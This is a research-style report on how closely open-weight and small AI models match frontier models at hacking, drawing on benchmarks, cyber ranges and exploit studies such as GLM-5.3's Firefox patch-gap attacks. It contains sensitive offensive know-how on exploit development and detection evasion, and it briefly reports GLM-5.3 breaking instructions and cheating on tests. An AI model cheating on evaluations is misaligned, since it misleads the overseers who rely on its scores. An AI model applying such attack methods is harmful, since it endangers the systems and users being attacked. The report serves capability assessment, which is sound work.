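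The best large models scored about 20 points higher at that time. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% in August, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Older large models scored closer to the small model. noze's *GLM-5.3* lists 43.2% for Z.ai's GLM-5 and 68.7% for its successor, GLM-5.1. Researchers were already testing GLM-5.1 in June, so the small model was at least two months behind the frontier, and probably more, since GLM-5.1 was not a frontier model.

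These comparisons are fair only if all the models received the same information about each flaw. CyberGym has four levels of information, and noze reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.45% of tasks with the least and 17.12% with the most. That fivefold difference is larger than the gap between most of the models on the leaderboard.

### AISLE's test of small models

A dispute about Claude Mythos Preview also centred on hints. When Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. The company said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help.

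AISLE, a company that builds AI systems for finding and fixing software flaws, showed cheaper models the relevant code for some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models recognised Anthropic's main example, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets an attacker take full control of a machine. One was gpt-oss-20b, which fits on a gaming graphics card and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

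AISLE gave each model one function from the FreeBSD operating system, with some background on how the system uses it, and asked the model to look for security flaws. The models had no tools and could not run the code. AISLE also tested them on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, and on a short piece of code that looks dangerous but is harmless.

After a reader pointed out that gpt-oss-20b still reported a flaw in the corrected FreeBSD function, AISLE gave the corrected version to the other models. The first three models in the table are small.

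| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the corrected code as safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw | Recognised the harmless code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 | C | Yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | B+ | No |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F | In 3 of 4 runs |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ | No |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− | Yes |

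The rankings changed completely from task to task. Qwen3 32B judged the FreeBSD flaw correctly but called the flawed OpenBSD code robust. On the harmless code, gpt-oss-20b did better than gpt-oss-120b and most of the Anthropic and OpenAI models AISLE tried. That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the code comes from a well-known set of exercises that is almost certainly in the models' training data, and because the newest Anthropic models in the test, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, got it right.

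Fort concluded that a company's advantage in this field comes more from the system it builds around a model than from the model itself. AISLE has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though it published the models' full answers.

The models did worse when AISLE asked how an attacker could use the FreeBSD flaw. They gave sensible general answers, but none of them found Mythos Preview's way around the main practical obstacle. Some suggested other ways around it, which AISLE did not test. Fort thinks Mythos Preview may have a real lead in this kind of inventive step.

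### Search and false alarms

The main objection is that AISLE had already done the hardest part. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated? Yes and no* says that the models knew which code to examine and what kind of problem to look for. Mythos Preview started from whole programs. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared AISLE's test to telling a needle from a single straw, when the real task is to find the needle in a haystack.

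Other tests show that a model can exploit more flaws when it is told where to look. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), models attacked 15 real web applications containing 110 flaws. Given only an application's address, GPT-5.5 found and exploited 16.1% of the flaws on average. When the researchers also told it which pages were vulnerable and what type of flaw each one had, the rate rose to 33.0%. GPT-5.5 did worst on deeply buried flaws, detecting only 11% of those six steps into an application, compared with 35% of those two steps in.

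False alarms make the search harder still. In AISLE's repeated runs on the corrected code, six models wrongly reported a flaw 12 times out of 18. If ten of a program's 10,000 functions had a serious flaw, a model that caught all ten but also flagged two-thirds of the sound functions would produce about 6,660 false alarms, or 666 for every real flaw. The true rate is probably lower, since most sound code looks less suspicious than code that once had a serious flaw. But even a 1% rate would produce about ten false alarms for every real flaw.

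Fort accepts much of this. The post calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve by themselves, and says they don't show that open models can find and exploit the FreeBSD flaw from start to finish. But Fort replies that no serious system has a model read a whole program at once. Anthropic's own set-up ranked files by how exposed they were to attack, then tested the suspected flaws by running the code. A system like that could use a cheap model to examine every function and use its other software to filter out the model's mistakes.

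AISLE later built a scanner along these lines. AISLE says in *System Over Model* that its engineers had to write a surprising amount of code just to read the small models' answers. GPT-5.4 nano, a small closed-weight model, could spot a flaw more than 20 years old but could not reliably put its findings in a standard format.

The reply is convincing for a company like AISLE, which had used its own system and a range of models to find more than 180 confirmed flaws. It is less convincing for a novice attacker, who would have to build such a system or get one from someone else. Small models can recognise some serious flaws when pointed to the right code, but AISLE's April test doesn't show that they can find those flaws unaided.

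### From a published fix to a working attack

When developers fix a flaw in an open-source program, anyone can compare the old and new code to see what changed. If the fix becomes public before users receive the update, attackers know where to look while most users are still vulnerable. This period is called the *patch gap*.

Epoch AI tested how well GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could exploit the patch gap in Mozilla's Firefox browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model built a working attack against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. A user only had to open a web page for the attack to read a file from their computer and send it to the attacker. Such an attack could steal saved passwords.

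Researchers gave GLM-5.3 the current version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public the day that version was released. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla describes its security fixes as ordinary improvements when it first publishes them, so the model had to work out which changes were security fixes. The researchers told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, and then it worked without help. They gave it up to 48 hours, but its fastest attempt took 12.

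Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole project cost more than $100,000, including early experiments and building a realistic test environment. An attacker starting from nothing would have to pay for some of that work, but could then attack one version after another for about $1,000 each.

The attacks on the most recent versions relied not only on the published fixes but also on a second flaw that nobody had made public. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which corrected it in Firefox 159 on October 27. The use of a second flaw makes the result more impressive, because GLM-5.3 did more than copy what the fixes revealed, but it also means that the same method may work less well against later versions.

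Epoch AI also spent about $100,000 on attacks against Google's Chrome browser with GLM-5.3, but they failed. Ament and colleagues don't see this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

GLM-5.3 is open but not small. Epoch AI used it through hosting companies and presented the work as a security exercise, and none of the companies' safeguards stopped the work. No one seems to have published a test of how a model that fits on one graphics card does on the same task.

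The closest comparison with a frontier model comes from Anthropic, which gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 Firefox fixes, eight of which it turned into working exploits. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* reports that Opus 4.8 managed two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each. GLM-5.3's six out of six doesn't mean that it is better than Mythos Preview, because Anthropic counted how many fixes the model could exploit, while Epoch AI let GLM-5.3 choose among all the available fixes and required only one successful attack per version.

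Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 only to selected security partners. By the end of October, the open model was widely available and had broken into six versions of Firefox. An open model therefore gained at least part of this ability four to seven months after Mythos Preview launched in April, which matches the lag AISI measured for hacking in general.

#### How quickly a fix has to arrive

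Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If a fix waits the full seven days and an attacker needs two days to exploit the flaw, users are exposed for five days. If the attacker needs only 12 hours, they are exposed for six and a half. Halving the attacker's time from two days to one would add only one day of exposure, while halving the wait to three and a half days would cut the exposure from five days to one and a half. Users who delay installing the update remain exposed for longer.

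The old delays between publishing a fix and releasing it to users were much more dangerous. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview had its first exploit within an hour of a Firefox fix becoming public, 18 days before the corrected version came out.

Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to deliver them, and move them from test versions to the main release faster. They also advise against publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws they fix.

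Secrecy may not protect users for long, however. Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes a developer whose agents found a flaw before the fix was public, using only a rough idea of what the flaw involved. Programs with private source code, such as Windows, are not safe either. Anthropic gave 21 fixes for the core of Windows to Mythos Preview, and the model built eight complete attacks. Epoch AI has not tested whether open models can do the same.

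### What novices can do with an agent

The people in these studies knew a lot about security, even when they left the work to the model. RAND tested less skilled people. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), 157 people attempted hacking exercises between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and half could not.

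The chatbots helped surprisingly little. On the easiest of the three exercises, they raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder exercises, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the early questions, which suggests that chatbots helped them get started more than they helped them finish. Half of the people with AI ran into at least one refusal, which also slowed them down.

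RAND then gave the same exercises to Anthropic's agent Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every exercise, each in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. Participants in the earlier trial had up to eight hours.

Instead of recruiting new novices, RAND's researchers used simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a program got stuck. They concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do the same. That is plausible, but a real novice might not notice when a program has got stuck. One model also used progress that another had made on the same target, so not every exercise started from scratch.

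The models in the retest were newer than those in the trial, and they could act directly instead of advising a person. RAND's results can't separate the effects of these two changes, but the second was probably important because novices no longer had to understand and follow a model's advice. Many novices in the biology study by Zhang and colleagues seem to have ignored or misunderstood good advice.

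Agent software does not slow the spread of this ability, because people can use it with open models too. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* ran both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 inside Claude Code. The timing of the spread therefore depends on when an open model becomes as capable as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. If AISI's lag of four to seven months applies to RAND's exercises, an open model reached that level between June and September 2026.

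It is harder to say when a small model could complete an attack from start to finish. A score of 63% on CyberGym suggests that specialised small models have some of the necessary skill, but CyberGym, unlike RAND's exercises, doesn't require a model to carry out a whole attack. Repeating RAND's exercises with a 27-billion-parameter model would be a cheap test, since the closed models cost less than $20 to run on all of them.

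## Why long attacks defeat weaker models

CyberGym and capture-the-flag exercises test how well a model handles one flaw at a time. To take over a company's network, a model has to complete dozens of steps in the right order, usually without a flag to confirm its progress. Weaker models do much worse at this than their results on single flaws suggest.

Leading models had the same weakness until recently. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reported success rates of about 70% on tests of security knowledge, but only 20% to 40% in scenarios where models had to attack and defend over many steps. The scenarios also include an opponent, so length alone may not explain the gap.

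### What a whole attack involves

An intruder often starts with control of one unimportant computer. They look for other machines they can reach from it, get into one with a stolen password or a software flaw, and repeat this until they reach something valuable.

Each step in a long attack depends on earlier ones. A password from the third machine might open only the ninth, so a model has to remember it and try it in the right place hours later. The model also has to decide when to gain more control over the machine it is on and when to move to another. If an attempt fails, it has to work out whether the idea was wrong or a command had a mistake. One stage may require web hacking and the next breaking encryption, so a model that is weak at either can get stuck.

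Remembering is hard because a long attack produces far more text than a model can read at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes one solution. When the text passes 130,000 tokens, software replaces the older part with a summary that the model writes. If the summary leaves out a password, the model may have to find it again.

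Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, built a benchmark called *CyScenarioBench* around these demands. The company studies real incidents to work out what the attacker needed before each move. It then builds new, private networks with similar obstacles, sometimes including simulated employees for the model to deceive. Typical failures include making plans that lead to a dead end and losing track of the network's real state, for example by trying to use access the model never obtained.

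### The range "The Last Ones"

AISI's 32-step cyber range "The Last Ones" also tests these abilities together. The model starts by exploring a simulated company network, which is divided into four separate sections, and has to end up in control of all of it. A model normally gets 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI counts the steps each model completes, but according to McFadyen and colleagues, the model learns only whether it has finished the whole attack. It therefore has to notice its own mistakes along the way.

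The range is easier than many real networks in ways besides its planted route and lack of defenders. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in from outside. There is no defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would normally set off an alert. The model can also fail at the same step many times and lose only tokens.

### How small errors add up

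The earlier example of a 32-step attack, in which one failure ends the attempt, follows a simple formula:

chance of completing the attack = pⁿ

Here *p* is the chance of success at each step, assumed to be constant, and *n* is the number of steps.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.5% | 85% |

Small models may be at the bottom of this table or below it. No open-weight model clearly reached 80% on AgentFloor's two-tool tasks. If a 32-step attack consisted of 16 such tasks, a model with an 80% chance of completing each one would finish the attack about 3% of the time.

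The formula is too simple, though, because models can correct mistakes. If a model with a 95% success rate per step notices every failure and retries each failed step once, its chance of finishing rises from 19% to 92%. If it notices only half of its failures, the chance is 43%. Two models with the same success rate per step can therefore have very different chances of finishing.

Those figures also assume that the second try is as likely to work as the first, but a model that lacks the skill for a step will probably fail again in the same way. Errors can also be correlated across steps, which sometimes helps a model finish. For example, a model that correctly understands the network's layout early on is more likely to get many later steps right. In the extreme case, a model with a 95% success rate on each step would get every step right in 95% of attempts and every step wrong in the other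 5%.

Steps also differ in difficulty. A model that succeeds 99.5% of the time at each of 31 steps but only 20% of the time at one hard step would finish about 17% of its attempts. That is almost the same as a model that succeeds 95% of the time at each of the 32 steps. To finish more often, the first model needs to get better at the hard step, while the second needs to make fewer mistakes throughout.

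Actual results on "The Last Ones" suggest that the later steps are harder. The table derives *p* from the share of attempts each model completed, then sums *p*, *p*² and so on up to *p*³² to get the average progress the formula implies. The actual figures come from UK AISI and CAISI, and from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

| Model | Attempts completed | Average steps implied by the formula | Actual average steps |
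|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 12 | 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, as tested in April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 18 | 22 |
| The two strongest US models in July 2026 | 13 of 20 | 26 | 28.5 |

If models were equally likely to fail at every step, many attempts would end early. In all three rows, models got further on average than the formula predicts. With so few attempts, any one of these differences could be due to chance. Models may also have stopped late because they ran out of tokens, even if the later steps were no harder.

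### What bigger budgets and newer models add

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It tested them on "The Last Ones" and on a second range, which involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system (a computer system that runs physical machinery).

With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps on "The Last Ones", while Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. Bigger budgets helped too. Progress rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

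steps completed ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Here *a* and *b* are constants for each model, so every doubling of the budget adds about the same number of steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the model.

In AISI's April tests, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens, about six more than with 10 million. It gained just under two steps each time the token budget doubled. At that rate, completing the remaining 16 steps would take several hundred times as many tokens. Using a better model helped far more, as Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps with the same 100 million tokens.

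Weaker models also make poorer use of a large token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found that until November 2025 many models soon stopped improving as they used more tokens, because they lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly. Extra tokens don't help a model that has already made a fatal error or keeps following the wrong path. Newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

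McFadyen and colleagues found the same split on "The Last Ones". Three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, but Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had stopped improving at a low level. A test with a small token budget can therefore make a weaker model look closer to the frontier than it would be in a long attack. The seven-model study found no plateau. The results may differ because McFadyen and colleagues used a numerical cut-off, counting a model as having plateaued once it gained less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens.

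The seven-model study also gives direct evidence that some steps take longer than others. The best attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps, but AISI estimated that those steps would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. On that estimate, the ten remaining steps would take an expert about 48 minutes each on average, compared with 16 minutes for the completed steps. AISI later estimated 20 hours for the whole attack.

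On the industrial range, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps. A model that succeeded at each step 95% of the time would complete all seven about 70% of the time, so this attack was hard for these models despite having few steps. Three months after the study's newest model came out, a later version of Mythos Preview completed this range in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

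Another way to measure progress is by how long a task would take a human expert. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the length of task that frontier models could complete 80% of the time doubled about every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind the frontier can complete tasks about a third to just over half as long as a frontier model can. The difference may be larger now, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well above the trend.

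### Security knowledge or reliability?

Irregular ran Kimi K3 on three sets of tests in August 2026. Its Atomic Tasks cover limited technical problems, CyScenarioBench covers whole attacks, and FrontierCyber asks models to break into real products with no planted flaw. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 solved several Atomic Tasks, including ones that involved forging certificates and exploiting a browser. K3 was also the first open-weight model Irregular had seen complete a CyScenarioBench scenario, but it completed no FrontierCyber challenges.

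Irregular concluded that K3 trails the best closed models more in reliability and efficiency over long attacks than in basic security knowledge. K3 often recovered from setbacks, but the best models were better at turning partial progress into a finished attack.

The pattern is clearer in GLM-5.2, an earlier open model. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), it had about the same technical depth as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on limited tasks. But it completed no CyScenarioBench scenarios, while the three closed models did better. GLM-5.2 often finished the first stage of an attack and then failed to build on it.

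Closed models had gone through the same stage. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex found that the model did well on separate tasks but completed no scenarios. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model still scored zero on CyScenarioBench. Irregular's later *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported average scores of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. The two models were much closer on single network-attack tasks, at 94% and 100%.

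These results support Irregular's explanation, but scores near the maximum can hide differences in skill. On FrontierCyber, where neither model scored near the maximum, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra was much better at finding and exploiting flaws, so its success in longer scenarios may not come from reliability alone.

K3 also seems to lack some advanced skills. UK AISI and CAISI gave models known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Chrome and asked them to build working exploits. The most serious outcome was running the model's own code on the target. K3 never achieved this in 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. Building an exploit can take many steps, so poor reliability may have contributed to K3's failures, but its weakness isn't limited to attacks on whole networks.

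Irregular's explanation also has to be weighed against AISI's caution that a stall alone doesn't show whether a model lacked a skill or lost track of the attack. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 before it stalled, and it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model.

A model can also fail a test before it reaches the part that measures the skill in question. AISI designed its industrial range to test attacks on physical machinery, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary computer systems. Its failure to complete the range is therefore weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

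Giving models hints can help separate the causes of failure. In the AGENTCYBERRANGE study, Liu and colleagues tested how well models could spread through a network after gaining a first foothold. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 31.7% of the tasks when told only where to start, and on 46.3% with more concrete hints. The study's most detailed hints describe the network's layout and name specific flaws. Missing information therefore explains some of the failures, but the model still failed more than half of the tasks with the hints.

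A more direct test would start GLM-5.2 at step 12 of "The Last Ones" with an accurate list of the machines and passwords it should have by then. If it succeeded, it had probably failed before because it lost track of that information, but if it failed again at the same step, it probably lacked the skill.

Reliability seems to be the main problem for GLM-5.2, while K3 probably needs better exploitation skills as well. This difference affects how quickly each could catch up with stronger models, because agent software can keep a list of passwords that a model would otherwise lose track of, but it can't make up for a model's inability to write an exploit.

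### When mistakes set off alarms

In a defended network, a failed step can reveal the attack as well as use up tokens. If each failure has a 5% chance of alerting someone who shuts the attack down, a model that fails five times avoids detection about 77% of the time, and one that fails 20 times avoids it about 36% of the time. The second model might still finish "The Last Ones", where failed attempts carry no such risk.

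Models can sometimes get past automatic defences. Liu and colleagues saw them alter their attacks to avoid security software on the target machines. But the models also left warning signs and triggered honeypots, fake targets meant to expose intruders.

The best models have recently become much better at attacking well-secured networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no planted attack route. Both models completed it in every finished run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The range still had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

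Models may be improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at carrying out whole attacks. In Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% and GPT-6 Astra 52%, although GPT-6 Astra did more than twice as well on whole attacks. If that pattern holds, active defenders could still stop many attacks by frontier models, and should stop a larger share of attacks by weaker models, which make more mistakes that defenders can notice.

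## How far open-weight models trail in hacking

In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models could hack about as well as closed-weight models released four to seven months earlier. Later tests have mostly given lags in the same range, although frontier and open models have both become much better at hacking since then. The open-weight models in these tests are far too large to run on a single consumer graphics card, so small models are probably further behind.

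### AISI's July 2026 estimate

AISI gave each model 70 narrow cyber tasks covering skills such as breaking encryption, attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, and 19 suit someone with three to ten. The other eight call for more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

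GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. This four-month lag held at all four levels of difficulty, although eight expert tasks are too few to rule out a larger gap on the hardest ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April, was comparable to Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. In issue 465 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Clark places V4 Pro a little lower, between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would put it five to eight months behind.

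Both open models did worse on cyber ranges. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier for hacking, so DeepSeek's lag on this range was more than seven months.

The estimate of four to seven months gives two separate lags rather than a margin of error. GLM-5.2 trails by four months on short tasks and by seven on long attacks. AISI is more confident in the four-month figure because it has many more short tasks than ranges for testing long attacks.

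For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. To compare the two years fairly, it used only an older set of 70 of its current 96 tasks. The earlier tests were internal, so outsiders can't easily judge how much the lag shrank. But CAISI (2026) likewise found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

AISI warned that the shorter lag might not last. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from February, but in April Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen. Open models had not yet shown that they could make similar jumps.

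### Kimi K3

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range "The Last Ones". Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, another closed model, completed it in two of ten attempts by the end of April, only a few weeks after Mythos Preview. The first open model to complete it was Kimi K3, a little over three months after Mythos Preview. It succeeded once in ten attempts when UK AISI and CAISI tested it in July.

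By then, the leading US models had improved, reaching step 28.5 on average, compared with step 17 for K3 and step 11 for GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 was "significantly below" the frontier.

That was true of the models' abilities in July, but the lag in months was not especially long. K3's average falls between those of Opus 4.6 (16 steps, February) and Mythos Preview (22 steps, April), which implies a lag of three to five months. The frontier had gained about 12 steps since February, so even a gap of more than 11 steps represents only months of progress.

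K3 was further behind at developing exploits. ExploitBench, the Carnegie Mellon University benchmark behind the Chrome tests described earlier, scores how far a model gets with each flaw. The model has to reach the flawed code and make it crash, then read and change memory that should be off limits, then take over the program's flow, and finally run code of its own choosing. K3 scored 32% without ever reaching the final stage, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

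Chrome may be an unusually hard target for open models, since GLM-5.3 later broke into Firefox but not Chrome.

The way Moonshot AI hosted K3 at the time limited which tests UK AISI and CAISI could run. Their overall hacking score for K3 therefore comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than other models' scores. K3 had the same token limit as every other model on "The Last Ones", which disadvantages models that write more text per step.

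### GLM-5.3 and Epoch AI's cyber index

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights for two weeks to finish safety checks. The model uses the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

Epoch AI has a hacking-only version of its capabilities index. In November, Barry reported that GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on this index, at a level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, GLM-5.3 would match the best closed models of January or February 2026, before the jump in April.

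In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) put the model closer to the frontier. They compare it with Mythos Preview, which is only about four months older, because both can build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic benefits if people see rival open models as dangerous, but GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox support the comparison. The two assessments can both be right, because an index averages many kinds of hacking, and a model may match Mythos Preview at one kind while being weaker at the rest.

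GLM-5.2 failed every whole-attack scenario that Irregular gave it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multistage attacks. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 broke its instructions and cheated to get correct answers, so anyone using its scores to measure the lag needs to check how it got them.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro on better-defended networks

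By autumn "The Last Ones" had become too easy for the best models, and UK AISI had built harder ranges. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) used three of these ranges to compare Moonshot AI's latest open-weight model with a closed Anthropic model from June.

The first range, Doing Life, is a small company network that follows basic security guidance. Every machine runs antivirus software, and the network blocks weaker ways of logging in. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps. In the second range, Doing Life Advanced, it starts outside with no password and can get in only through a vulnerable website. The third range, Zero Energy, has no planted route. The results below come from *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026).

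| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Completed 3 of 10, average step 20 | Completed 2 of 10, average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed none, best attempt reached step 21 |
| Zero Energy | Completed 0 of 12 | Completed 0 of 12 |

Moonshot AI announced K3.1 Pro about four and a half months after Mythos 5 came out, and published the weights in early November. Open models had therefore made the same jump as the frontier after about the same delay as before. The attacks they could carry out were now much more serious, because "Doing Life" is closer to a real company's network than "The Last Ones".

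On Doing Life, the two models also got stuck at similar points, usually near the end of the attack. K3.1 Pro's seven failed attempts reached about step 19 on average, and Mythos 5's eight failed attempts reached about step 18.

With only 10 to 12 attempts per range, AISI can't rule out modest differences between the models. The tie on Zero Energy is even less informative, because both models failed every attempt and may still differ a lot in ability. K3.1 Pro's lag could also be longer than four and a half months. It would be about six and a half months if Mythos Preview, which is two months older than Mythos 5, could do equally well on these ranges.

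AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, so the model might otherwise have done even better.

### Zero Energy and the new frontier

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI expected the range to resist AI models for much longer than it did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed the range in all 12 attempts, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 attempts that ran to the end.

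The newer model was also much faster. Its median time was 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra, and its quickest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Both models formed theories about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13, within ten days of Moonshot AI publishing K3.1 Pro's weights. The best closed model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and K3.1 Pro succeeded in none of its 12. That difference is too large to be luck. A model with even a one-in-five chance of success would fail 12 attempts in a row only about 7% of the time.

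The setup error that gave the Astra models extra access still makes their result somewhat less impressive. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra failed against fully hardened targets.

Nobody can yet say how many months open models are behind on Zero Energy, because none of them has completed it. AISI expects open models to reach the abilities of today's closed models during 2027, according to Faisal.

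### Task length and token budgets

Researchers can also measure the lag by how long tasks take human experts, as AISI did for progress at the frontier. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a 2026 study of this kind by Lyptus Research, an AI safety company that worked with ten professional security experts. With two million tokens per task, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours. Among models released since 2024, this task length had doubled every 5.7 months.

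Z.ai's GLM-5, an earlier open-weight model, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. That lag equals the doubling time for the length of tasks models can complete, so GLM-5 should manage tasks of roughly an hour and a half, about half as long as the best closed models manage.

The length of task a model can manage, measured in hours, depends heavily on the token budget. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3-Codex retry the tasks it had failed with a budget of ten million tokens, that length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At one doubling every 5.7 months, a gain that large would take ten months. Some of the improvement may come from the retry itself, since a model that fails once can succeed the next time by luck.

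Differences in test set-up can matter even more. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes a June 2025 study with a similar method in which the best models managed only six-minute tasks. If frontier models had gone from six minutes to three hours by February 2026, the length of tasks they could complete would have doubled about every seven weeks. Neither study found a trend nearly that fast. The 2025 study gave models only one attempt at each task, which probably explains much of the difference.

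A lag in months is less sensitive to these choices, as long as all the models in a study have the same budget. A larger budget lengthens the lag only if it helps the frontier model more than the open one. AISI repeated its July comparison on all 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per task, 20 times the original. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same closed models. Token limits may matter more on ranges, where weaker models gain less from extra tokens.

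### Untapped ability and sudden jumps

AISI thinks its July results slightly underestimate open models' hacking ability. It did not adapt its agent software to these models or otherwise try to improve their performance, which a determined attacker could spend weeks doing.

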